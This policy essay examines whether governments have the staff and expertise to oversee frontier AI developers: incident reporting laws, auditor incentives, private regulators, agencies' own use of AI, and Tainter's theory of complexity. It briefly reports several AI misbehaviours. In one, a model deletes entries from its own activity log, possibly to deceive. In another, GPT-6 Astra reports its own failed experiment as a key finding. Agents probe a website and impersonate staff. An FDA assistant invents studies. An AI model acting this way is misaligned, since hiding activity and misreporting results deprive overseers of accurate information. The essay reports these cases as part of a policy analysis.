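Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software, and an engineer notices that the model has been deleting entries from its activity log. The company must find out whether this was deception or a bug, which takes people who know the model well. Its lawyers must then decide whether the deletions show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If they decide the deletions don't, the company files no report, and the state will probably never learn of the incident unless an employee speaks up.

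Suppose the company does report, on 16 March. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A three-sentence report could meet these requirements. An official with no knowledge of AI could check that the report is complete, but it would take an expert to know what else to ask, such as what the model did while the log was incomplete, or whether a model already on sale had the same training.

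The emergency office may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. SB 53 does not let the office order the company to do anything. The attorney general can sue if the company broke its own framework, but to prove that, the state's lawyers would need an expert to compare the framework with what the engineers did. They could hire one for the case, as lawyers often do, but hiring one to read every report is harder because nobody knows in advance which reports matter.

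New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If the company concluded on 10 March that the deletions were deception, its New York report would be due by 13 March, three days before California's. If it took until 20 March to decide, the New York report would not be due until 23 March. An official would need some expertise to tell whether the company's investigation had to take that long.

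### Who can audit a developer, and what they need to see

Illinois leaves most of the checking to private auditors. According to Latham & Watkins, from 2028 developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party to audit them every year, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. The state then needs to do little more than confirm that the audit took place and read the result.

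Few organisations are ready to do these audits. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research have the technical skill but small staffs. Accounting firms have thousands of people who know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, and security firms know how to attack computer systems. Both would need to recruit people who understand frontier models, in competition with developers and governments.

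The skill an auditor needs depends on what they have to check. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois's auditors must confirm that a company complies with its own standards. An accountant could establish that a company ran a test it had promised to run, but only a specialist could tell whether the test was capable of detecting the danger. Compliance audits also give companies a reason to promise less, because modest promises are easier to keep. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models crossed certain limits. An Illinois auditor could still find all four in compliance with their weakened standards.

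Auditors also need much more access than ordinary users have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, which can reveal an ability that the safeguards normally hide. The third kind, which the paper also recommends, is access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor checking compliance with a framework would need this third kind most, since the auditor can't learn from a model's answers whether managers ignored a warning.

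The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how a company can limit a private audit. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Their report still revealed a great deal, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But it could not determine whether OpenAI should have stopped sooner, the question a regulator would care about most.

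### When the audited firm pays

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault, and the client will leave with probability *p* if the auditor reports it. If the auditor hides the fault, it will lose its licence, and therefore all its clients, with probability *q*. If it has *n* equally valuable clients, reporting the fault is the more profitable choice only when *q* is greater than *p*/*n*. If *p* is 50%, *q* must exceed 0.5% for an auditor with 100 clients, but 25% for an auditor with two. Few companies build frontier models, so an auditor that specialises in them would have only a handful of clients and would need close supervision to stay honest.

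A large accounting firm has more to lose, but this is less reassuring than the formula suggests. Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in fees in 2000, under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. Those fees mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled Enron, so the people approving its accounts did not share the firm's interest in its reputation.

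Bond ratings offer unusually direct evidence that who pays a rater affects its judgments. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them, but rose to match Moody's once it began charging issuers. The rise was largest where the fees were likely to be high or the bonds were weak, which suggests that it came from the fees rather than from better information gained through closer contact with issuers.

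The best experiment on fixing the problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians remeasured some of the same chimneys, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

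Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from who paid. It also depended on repeat measurements that a trained technician could make with standard equipment. The closest equivalent for AI would be a second team rerunning an auditor's tests, which works for measuring a model's hacking skill but much less well for judging whether a company's safety culture is sound. Still, a weak government could assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund,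 because neither takes much knowledge of AI. Illinois did not adopt either measure, and its law has each developer retain its own auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Checking the auditors can also be expensive. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million, paid mostly by those companies. In 2024 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, though they picked many of the riskier ones. The inspections seem to help. Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect reported doubts about a client's survival and weaknesses in its controls more often than auditors in countries that refused the board entry. AI would need a far smaller inspectorate, since there are few developers,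 but its staff would have to be at least as skilled as the auditors they inspect.

### Licensing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go much further than audits in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would write their own detailed rules, build monitoring tools and compete for clients. The government would watch the results and suspend the licence of any regulator whose clients did badly.

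Licensed private regulators are attractive to a government short of technical staff because they can pay market salaries and change their methods without a new law. Hadfield and Clark recognise that developers might choose the most lenient regulator, but argue that a lenient regulator would miss its targets and lose its licence.

Officials can compare regulators by counting accidents when accidents are frequent, as with cars, but not when they are rare catastrophes. Suppose the developers under one regulator each have a 1% chance of a disaster every year, and those under another each have a 2% chance. Officials would need about 2,300 developer-years of experience under each regulator to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference statistically. With five developers per regulator, that would take about 460 years.

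Officials could instead test the regulators directly. They might plant known faults in a practice model or a set of company records and count how many each regulator finds. About 30 faults would be enough to tell a regulator that finds 90% from one that finds 60%. Government experts would have to invent realistic faults and keep them secret. A small team could do this, while watching every developer would take a much larger one.

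California adopted a modest version of the idea in two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for naming independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The registry must open by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. An earlier draft of SB 813, sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom, would have set up a commission to write both minimum and more demanding standards. The Assembly committee described the verification organisations in that draft as "effectively super-auditors".

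The laws regulate who may audit, but the state does not yet require frontier developers to have an audit. Newsom has since moved to close that gap. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations from a state report on which Hadfield advised. They call for baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent checks throughout a model's development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom has also told agencies to speed up the two audit laws. But the report's proposals are still only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January.

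The main weakness of Illinois's audits is that companies choose the standards the auditor checks them against. State-written standards would fix this, but they would require much more expertise than California has budgeted for. California officials would have to write the standards, revise them as models change, and know enough to use the shutdown power on the right model.

### The federal effort to override the states

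All of this depends on the federal government leaving the state laws in place. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so unless Congress passes a new law, the task force has to persuade judges that a state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

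The practical argument for a single national law is strong, and technical capacity is a better reason for one than the risk of conflicting state rules. Few people can read an incident report from a frontier developer and know what to ask next. Fifty states cannot each employ a team of them, but one federal office could, and CAISI already has some of the right staff. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's audit laws partly because it feared that states would adopt different rules. However, California, New York and Illinois ask for similar frameworks, and Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers see the three laws as a de facto national standard covering about 40% of the American AI market.

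OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, which would give a federal office something to enforce. But if Congress overrode the state laws without first creating such requirements, developers would no longer have to report incidents to anyone in the United States, and CAISSI would still depend on their voluntary cooperation.

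## Government agencies using AI to make up for lost staff

AI might do some of the work of the staff that governments have lost. If so, faster progress in AI would restore state capacity instead of outpacing it, and a government could shrink while its oversight held steady or improved.

The argument assumes that AI can do the former staff's tasks, that agencies can obtain and use it, that someone can check its output, and that the time or money saved will go to oversight rather than other work or further cuts. Agencies have had little trouble obtaining AI, but few have carefully measured what it does for them.

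### The drug regulator's assistant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and medical devices. Its parent department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May. In June the agency launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes Elsa's development. The first version summarised reports of side effects, compared drug labels and suggested which sites to inspect first, but staff had to find the documents and enter them by hand. By May 2026, when the agency released Elsa 4.0, the FDA had merged more than 40 data systems into one platform that reviewers can use Elsa to search.

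FDA staff took up AI tools quickly. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90% of the agency's reviewers were using them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The evidence that the tools save time is much weaker. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said one reviewer had told him that a job of two to three days now took six minutes, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Launches Its AI Tool 'Elsa' Ahead of Schedule*. But R&D World reported that another employee had told Politico the agency wasn't "anywhere near" saving significant time on product reviews.

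Two to three working days is 16 to 24 hours, so Makary's anecdote implies that Elsa was 160 to 240 times as fast. If the reviewer then spent half a day checking the result, the whole job would be only four to six times as fast, which would still be an excellent gain. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on how long the checking takes.

In June 2025 officials claimed that Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, could not hallucinate, or invent facts, when staff used it on a library of documents, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The next month, three employees told CNN that it had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque,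 2025) reports that other employees found it accurate and helpful. An error rate would settle the matter, but BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* could not establish whether the FDA had an effective way to measure one.

These complaints may no longer apply, because the FDA has since switched the underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. The people in charge have changed too. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left by July, and that a former FDA AI official found it unclear who now governed the agency's AI work.

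In November 2026, 17 months after Elsa's launch, the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs, and the shortage was affecting drug companies, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Elsa had not made up for the lost staff. It may still have helped, since nobody knows how long reviews would have taken without it.

### Contracts, rules and office work

ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer from the US administration's cost-cutting office had written a program that asked an OpenAI model which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts and valued over 1,000 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had already cancelled about two dozen of the flagged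 contracts, but could not show that the tool was the reason.

A current model could read every contract in full, so the false values are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The choice of engineer is a more lasting problem. He had no experience in health care or government, so he was poorly qualified to tell the model which services a hospital can do without.

The Transportation Department hopes to use Gemini to draft regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that officials wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and that a presenter had told staff Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Both figures were hopes rather than measured results, and even if they come true, drafting is only part of making a rule. For example, if a rule takes twelve months, four of them for drafting, cutting the drafting to one month would shorten the whole process to nine months. At METR's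 current pace, AI time horizons would grow about 6-fold in nine months, compared with 10-fold in twelve. That would be an improvement, but the rule would still be written for a much earlier generation of models.

Britain has better measurements of how much time AI saves. In the last three months of 2024, its Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. The US government has lost about 12% of its workforce, so each remaining employee would have to produce about 14% more to make up for it. A saving the size of Britain's would cover less than half of that.

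The British estimate of time saved is also probably too high, because it relies on employees' own estimates. The Department for Business and Trade studied about 1,000 Copilot licences over the same period and compared users with colleagues on set tasks. Users wrote, summarised and made slides faster, but their slides were worse, and their data analysis was slower and less accurate. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. Both trials used models from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what an office could achieve today.

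### What current models can do

Epoch AI tests newer models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

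In results Hong published in November, the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard. These failures sound worse than they are, because Epoch had dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt, leaving tasks that AI had not yet mastered.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, and one of their mistakes is directly relevant to AI oversight. Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra restricted those models so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A government tester who trusted the report would have underestimated those models.

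The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares AI's work on real freelance projects with work by paid professionals. Human judges found that the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test began and on 15.8% with Fable 5. Many of the projects involve 3D design, video or architecture, so the score may understate how useful AI would be to an agency that mostly reads and writes documents.

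Cost is unlikely to hold agencies back for long. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance was falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and Epoch's September 2026 estimate is about 13-fold. At Epoch's rate, AI work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. An agency that always wants the newest model will save less, because much of the progress has come from models that cost more to run.

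### Checking the output

Even if AI were free, staff would still have to spend time checking its work. Suppose an office gives AI a share *s* of its tasks. Checking each result takes a fraction *c* of the time the task used to take, and staff have to redo a fraction *r* of those tasks. The office then saves *s*(1 − *c* − *r*) of its working time. If *s* is 40%, *c* is 30% and *r* is 40%, the saving is 12%, just enough to make up for losing 12% of its staff. But if the experts were the ones who left, and the remaining staff need twice as long to check each result, *c* rises to 60% and the office saves no time.

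An office can avoid this only by checking less. The FDA makes Elsa available to all its staff, from scientific reviewers to investigators, and has promised that human experts will verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs. Athni warns that sudden cuts could leave too few people to keep that promise. The merged platform also makes a missed mistake more serious, since an error Elsa makes when retrieving or summarising data can spread to later stages of a review.

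Better models do not necessarily make checking easier. Anyone can catch an invented study by looking it up, but Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 often works at an expert's level and that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. If he is right, non-experts will catch fewer of the mistakes that are left. Having a second model check the work helps only partly, because Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

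Experts who stay may also lose skill. Athni worries that reviewers who read Elsa's summaries instead of the original evidence will become worse at spotting errors. Some evidence from medicine supports this concern. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth fell from 28% before they began using it to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

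*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) says that an agency needs people who can buy an AI system, test it before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to retire it. The FDA lost some of its senior people in this role.

### More requests, comments and attacks

AI also gives agencies more to do. The FDA handles about 12,000 freedom-of-information requests a year, and the number is growing by 20% annually. One of its managers said AI tools let the agency process them 85% more efficiently, according to RAPS. If that means the same staff can handle 1.85 times as many requests, growth at that rate will cancel the gain in just over three years. If it means each request takes 85% less time, it will take about ten years. The manager did not attribute the growth to AI, but AI makes detailed requests easier to write.

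Public comments on proposed rules are more vulnerable. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early text generator to submit 1,001 comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. US agencies have to respond to every significant objection, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency misses one. AI can sort a thousand copies of the same complaint in minutes, but a thousand different technical objections are much harder to handle because someone has to decide which ones have merit.

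The same imbalance could affect frontier AI. A developer can use its own models to produce a very long safety report at almost no cost, while California has budgeted for two people at its emergency office to receive such material. They could have an AI model summarize the report, but summaries are least reliable when the writer has buried or left out the important part.

AI agents also attack computer systems, sometimes without anyone intending it. Epoch AI reported three incidents in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's safety test. The agents reached no private data, but Epoch's staff still had to investigate. A government agency has far more systems to defend, and the engineers who defend them are among the technical staff the US government has mostly failed to replace.

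### Tools from the companies under oversight

An office that oversees frontier developers will probably have to use their products, since no government makes a comparable model. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of their assistants for $1, and Google charged even less. These prices will probably rise, and by then an agency may have reorganised its work around the tool.

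The FDA's move from Claude to Gemini shows that an agency can change suppliers, which makes it less dependent on any single company but not on the few that make the best models. An agency can also lose access suddenly. An office that relied on Fable 5 in June 2026 would have lost it for 19 days because of a dispute between the Commerce Department and Anthropic.

Confidentiality matters more when the supplier is also the subject of an investigation. If officials used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI, their questions could reveal what they suspected, unless they ran the model where the company could not see the questions. The FDA says that Elsa's model is not trained on what its staff enter or on data from the companies it regulates. An AI regulator would need stricter terms that also limit who can read the questions.

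Officials could instead run an open-weight model on their own computers, so that no developer could withdraw it or watch them use it. Mantell and Stewart report that the best of these models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. At the current pace of progress measured by METR, a model that far behind would have a time horizon a third or a quarter as long. It would be good enough for sorting documents, but the gap would matter a great deal for finding flaws in the newest models.

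### Routine administration and frontier models

AI can probably help agencies more with routine administration than with judging frontier models, because agencies can measure its errors more easily in routine work. If a random sample of 300 cases contains no mistakes, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The FDA could recheck 300 information requests a year, or 2.5% of the total. An office that assesses ten frontier models a year would need 30 years to collect as many cases. Its experts would also disagree about some of the right answers, as METR's and Anthropic's experts did about how to interpret the evidence on Anthropic's research.

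Some of the work of testing frontier models produces results that people can check. An AI agent can try thousands of ways around a model's safeguards, and a specialist need only look at those that worked. Agents can also write test software and search activity logs that no team could read in full. A small centre could therefore find out much more with AI. Work that requires judgement is harder to delegate to AI. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment shows how a confidently worded report can mislead someone who does not know what to check.

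The testing centre benefits from time saved elsewhere in government only if the government turns that time into money and moves the money to the centre. British civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day with AI. At that rate, 17 employees together save about one working day every day, but this does not make any of them an AI specialist.

Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, argues more hopefully that competition over AI pushes states to build capacity, much as war pushed earlier states to collect taxes and train officials. Wang finds this pattern in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, but chose countries that had all expanded their capacity and judged them largely by official statements, strategies and new institutions. The study therefore cannot show how often competition has this effect. The capacity is also mainly for developing AI, and a government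 can spend billions on data centres without hiring anyone to test the models that run in them.

When an agency cuts staff before adopting AI, any time the AI saves first has to make up for the lost staff. The FDA dismissed 3,500 employees two months before it launched its AI tool, Elsa, so the first hours Elsa saves go to work those employees used to do.

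## Whether growing complexity wears governments down

AI might do some of the work of officials who have left, but one theory of weak government implies that extra staff, human or artificial, would achieve little. On this view, governments keep adding rules, offices and specialists to solve problems, until each addition's burden outweighs its benefit. If that describes the United States, the cuts since 2025 may have done little harm, and refilling the posts would not help much.

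### Tainter's theory of collapse

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), developed the best-known version to explain why Rome, the lowland Maya cities and other societies fell apart. A society is more complex, in Tainter's sense, if it is larger and has more distinct parts, more specialised roles and more ways of coordinating them. Collapse is a large loss of that complexity within a few decades. The theory rests on four premises:

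1. Societies are organisations for solving problems.
2. They need energy to maintain themselves, which before fossil fuels mostly meant human labour.
3. Greater complexity costs more per person.
4. When societies solve problems by adding complexity, its marginal return (the extra benefit from one more rule, office or specialist, compared with its cost) often begins to fall.

The fourth premise is the least obvious. Tainter bases it on the idea that people first try general solutions that take few resources, so the problems that remain need solutions that take more. In a Soviet study from 1924, each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by an average of 14.5%, the third year by 8%, and the next three by 4% to 5% each.

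Some of the other evidence is weaker. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, reports that the productivity of American health care, measured as life expectancy divided by the share of national income spent on health, fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. Doubling that share halves the measure if life expectancy stays the same, so the fall mostly reflects the rise in spending.

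Falling returns on complexity make a society vulnerable because it uses up its reserves on routine costs. A war or famine that it would once have survived can then destroy it. Its taxpayers and provinces also get less for their money, so they have more reason to break away. Tainter argues that for many of them, collapse is a rational way to cut their costs.

Collapse also requires that no neighbour is strong enough to take over, so Tainter thinks no modern country can collapse alone. A neighbour would absorb it, a larger power or an international lender would support it, or its own people would keep paying for complexity however little they got in return. The last outcome is the most relevant to a rich country whose government works badly.

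### Rome's army and its coins

Conquest paid well at first, because Rome seized wealth that its neighbours had built up over generations. Once expansion stopped, Rome had to govern and defend the provinces out of each year's farm taxes. Emperors who ran short of money put less silver in the denarius, the main silver coin. Its average silver content fell from 92% under Nero (died AD 68) to 58% under Septimius Severus (died AD 211). By the 260s a newer coin, supposedly worth two denarii, was less than 5% silver.

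After fifty years of invasions and civil wars, the emperors Diocletian and Constantine rebuilt the state and made it larger. The army grew from just over 300,000 men before 235 to between 500,000 and 600,000, and taxes rose to pay for it. By 422, more than a third of the imperial land in one African province was abandoned. Contemporaries recorded that both rich and poor sometimes wished the barbarians would free them from the empire.

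Perhaps Tainter's best evidence is that the invasions Rome failed to stop in the early fifth century were smaller than those it had defeated in the late third. This suggests that the empire had become weaker rather than that its enemies had become stronger.

But Rome is a poor example of a state ruined by officials and paperwork. Its civil service had little more than 30,000 people in the fifth century, for an empire of tens of millions. Tainter estimates that the enlarged administration cost about as much as two or three extra legions, much less than the army's growth did.

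The falling silver content of Rome's coins has another possible explanation. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, point out that Tainter's book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. If silver was running out, even a lean government might have had to debase its coins. They also cite a historian who counted about 210 theories of Rome's fall, so fitting the facts is not enough to show that any one theory is right.

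### How cheaper administration moves the limit

An invented example shows how falling returns would work. Suppose a government with complexity *C* gets benefits of 20√*C* and has costs of 2*C*. Each extra unit of complexity adds 2 in cost and about 10/√*C* in benefit, which shrinks as *C* grows. The two are equal when *C* is 25, where net benefit peaks at 100 − 50 = 50. Beyond that point, more complexity adds more cost than benefit, and at *C* = 100 the government only breaks even.

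Now suppose AI halves the cost, from 2*C* to *C*.

| | Before AI | After AI halves the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity with the highest net benefit | 25 | 100 |
| Spending at that point | 50 | 100 |
| Net benefit at that point | 50 | 100 |
| Complexity at which net benefit reaches zero | 100 | 400 |

If the government stayed at *C* = 25, its spending would halve and its net benefit would rise to 75. Quadrupling its complexity would raise the net benefit further, but the government would then spend twice as much as it did before AI. Cheaper administration therefore postpones the limit but gives the government a reason to add complexity.

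These functions are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real government. In Tainter's version, the curve eventually turns down, so too much complexity reduces the total benefit. The example also assumes that AI halves costs and leaves the benefits unchanged. Costs might fall by less, because companies can use AI too. Tainter describes a spiral in which lobbyists find loopholes and regulators close them, and AI would speed up both sides.

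Tainter expected information technology to lower the cost of organisation only temporarily, because improvements in technology also bring diminishing returns. Butterick's essay *The collapse of complex societies*, which connects Tainter's theory to AI, explains that better software can make a court system or an army cheaper to run but cannot easily replace it. The difficulty of replacing such institutions is less certain now that AI can do part of an official's job, although someone must still have the authority to decide a case and answer for the decision.

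### Attempts to model the theory

Bardi and colleagues tried to reproduce Tainter's curve with a simple simulation. In the simulation, natural resources feed an economy, part of the economy turns into bureaucracy, and everything ends up as pollution. Each flow depends on the sizes of the stocks it connects. Bureaucracy, which here includes armies, courts and priests, helps production but also drains the economy.

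When Bardi and colleagues plotted production against the size of the bureaucracy, they got a loop. The two grow together at first, but when the bureaucracy shrinks, production is lower than it was at the same size during growth. Halving the bureaucracy therefore doesn't restore earlier prosperity. They think this resembles the present, when governments cut spending without regaining their former efficiency, but they give no data on modern governments.

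The simulation only weakly supports the idea that bureaucracy causes decline. A simpler version, with only resources and an economy, produced a similar curve without any separate bureaucracy. The curve loops because the resources run out. The same happens in the paper's data on American whaling, where the ships ran short of whales. The result would apply to a modern agency only if something it depended on had run out. Experienced staff might be an example, but an agency can replace them, though slowly.

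Other researchers have modelled the more familiar complaint that offices grow whether or not they have more work, which the British writer C. Northcote Parkinson noticed in the 1950s. Tainter uses Parkinson's figures for the Admiralty, which ran the British navy. Between 1914 and 1967, its officials and clerks increased from 4,366 to 33,574, while large warships fell from 542 to 114. Tainter gives the staff increase as 769%, but it is 669%.

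Parkinson blamed the growth of the Admiralty's staff on officials who wanted subordinates. Tainter rejects that explanation because administrative staff also became a larger share of the workforce in private industry, where waste costs money. The Admiralty may have had more to administer per ship, as ships came to need radar, missiles and nuclear reactors.

In *Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008), Klimek, Hanel and Thurner turned Parkinson's explanation into equations. Each year a share γ of junior staff quit and a share *p* are promoted, and each promoted official gets *r* new subordinates. Before retirements, the number of junior staff is multiplied by 1 − γ − *p* + *rp* each year. If 1% quit, 5% are promoted and each promoted official gets three subordinates, junior staff grow by 9% a year. If one in six quit instead, as in the US government's worst twelve months, they shrink by about 7%.

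This shows how an office could grow without having more work to do, but it doesn't show that real offices grow this way. The equations don't include a measure of work, so they can't be used to tell whether an official is needed.

The same paper compares cabinets in 197 countries and territories. Countries with more than about 20 ministers tend to score below average on human development and political stability. Klimek and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which larger groups split into factions more often. But political division could instead be the cause of large cabinets, because leaders of divided countries often hand out ministries to keep rival groups loyal. The researchers averaged the scores of all countries with the same cabinet size before looking for a pattern, which hides how much those countries differ.

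### Objections to the theory

Complexity has no agreed unit. Tainter counts officials, soldiers and years of schooling, while Bardi and colleagues use the size of the army for Rome and the output of services for the modern world. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), which also builds on Tainter, notes that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce. Without a common measure, nobody can say whether the United States has passed the peak of the curve.

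Tainter also chose the cases knowing how they ended, and all three societies that the book studies in detail collapsed. To show that falling returns predict collapse, one would need to know how many societies had falling returns and survived. Tainter says that the examples of falling returns in modern economies were "chosen eclectically" and do not amount to a rigorous study of any country.

The theory is also hard to refute. The eastern half of the Roman Empire had many of the same institutions as the western half but lasted about a thousand years longer. Tainter argues that the east could not collapse as the west did because Persia would have taken over a failing eastern empire. That may be true, but it means that either outcome fits the theory. A fair test would measure a state's returns on complexity in advance and then see what happened.

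Tainter also doesn't fully explain why a government would go past the best point on the curve. New problems keep arising, but officials could drop an old programme when they start a new one. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* calls this the book's main gap and collects its partial answers, such as the loophole spiral and the public's habit of treating each new benefit as the minimum. Both plausibly explain why complexity is hard to remove, but they concern politics more than economics.

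### Rules, patches and procedures

Three American writers offer narrower accounts of overloaded government that are easier to check. In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, blames rules that accumulate because nobody removes the old ones. When claims overwhelmed California's unemployment office in 2020, one employee with 17 years of service still called himself the new guy, because longer-serving colleagues knew rules he had not yet mastered. Hiring more people slowed the work at first, because the few who understood the rules had to stop and help the new hires.

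The political scientist Steven Teles blames the complexity of American policy on the way Congress makes it. *Kludgeocracy in America* (2013) argues that a bill has to get past so many people with the power to block it that patching an old programme is easier than replacing it. Each of those people can also demand a concession, which complicates the result further. Much of the burden falls on citizens, for instance in the hours they spend on tax returns.

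In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argues that lawyers have loaded agencies with procedures such as consultations, reviews and court challenges because they believe these make government fairer. In practice, he argues, they slow agencies down and give well-funded companies more chances to block a rule. But procedure also has benefits, such as a public record of the reasons for a decision, which the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic lacked.

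All three accounts imply that a government could do more with the same staff if it had fewer rules, patches or procedures. They also imply that cutting staff while keeping the rules makes things worse. Tainter's theory is less clear on this, because it counts officials and the rules they apply as parts of the same complexity.

### Do the US cuts count as simplification?

None of these accounts explains the loss of about 12% of the US federal workforce, which was a political choice. The government could still pay its staff, unlike Rome when its unpaid Germanic troops overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

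Tainter's theory matches the argument for the cuts better than it explains what caused them. Years before the cuts, an Econlib post (2010) applied the theory to the US government and quoted the claim that overgrown societies cannot downsize in an orderly way. If the government was past the point where added complexity helps, shedding staff should have left services about as good as before. Instead, callers to the IRS waited much longer. This evidence comes from only one agency in a disrupted year, but it fits Pahlka's account better, since fewer people were applying the same tax code.

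The theory also doesn't specify who should go, and the choice makes a large difference. In the invented example, before AI, a government at *C* = 64 has benefits of 160 and costs of 128, for a net benefit of 32. If it removes the least useful half of its complexity, its net benefit rises to 49. If it removes half at random, and the parts work independently, benefits and costs both halve and the net benefit falls to 16. The resignation programme was closer to a random cut than to a careful one, because agencies had little say over who left.

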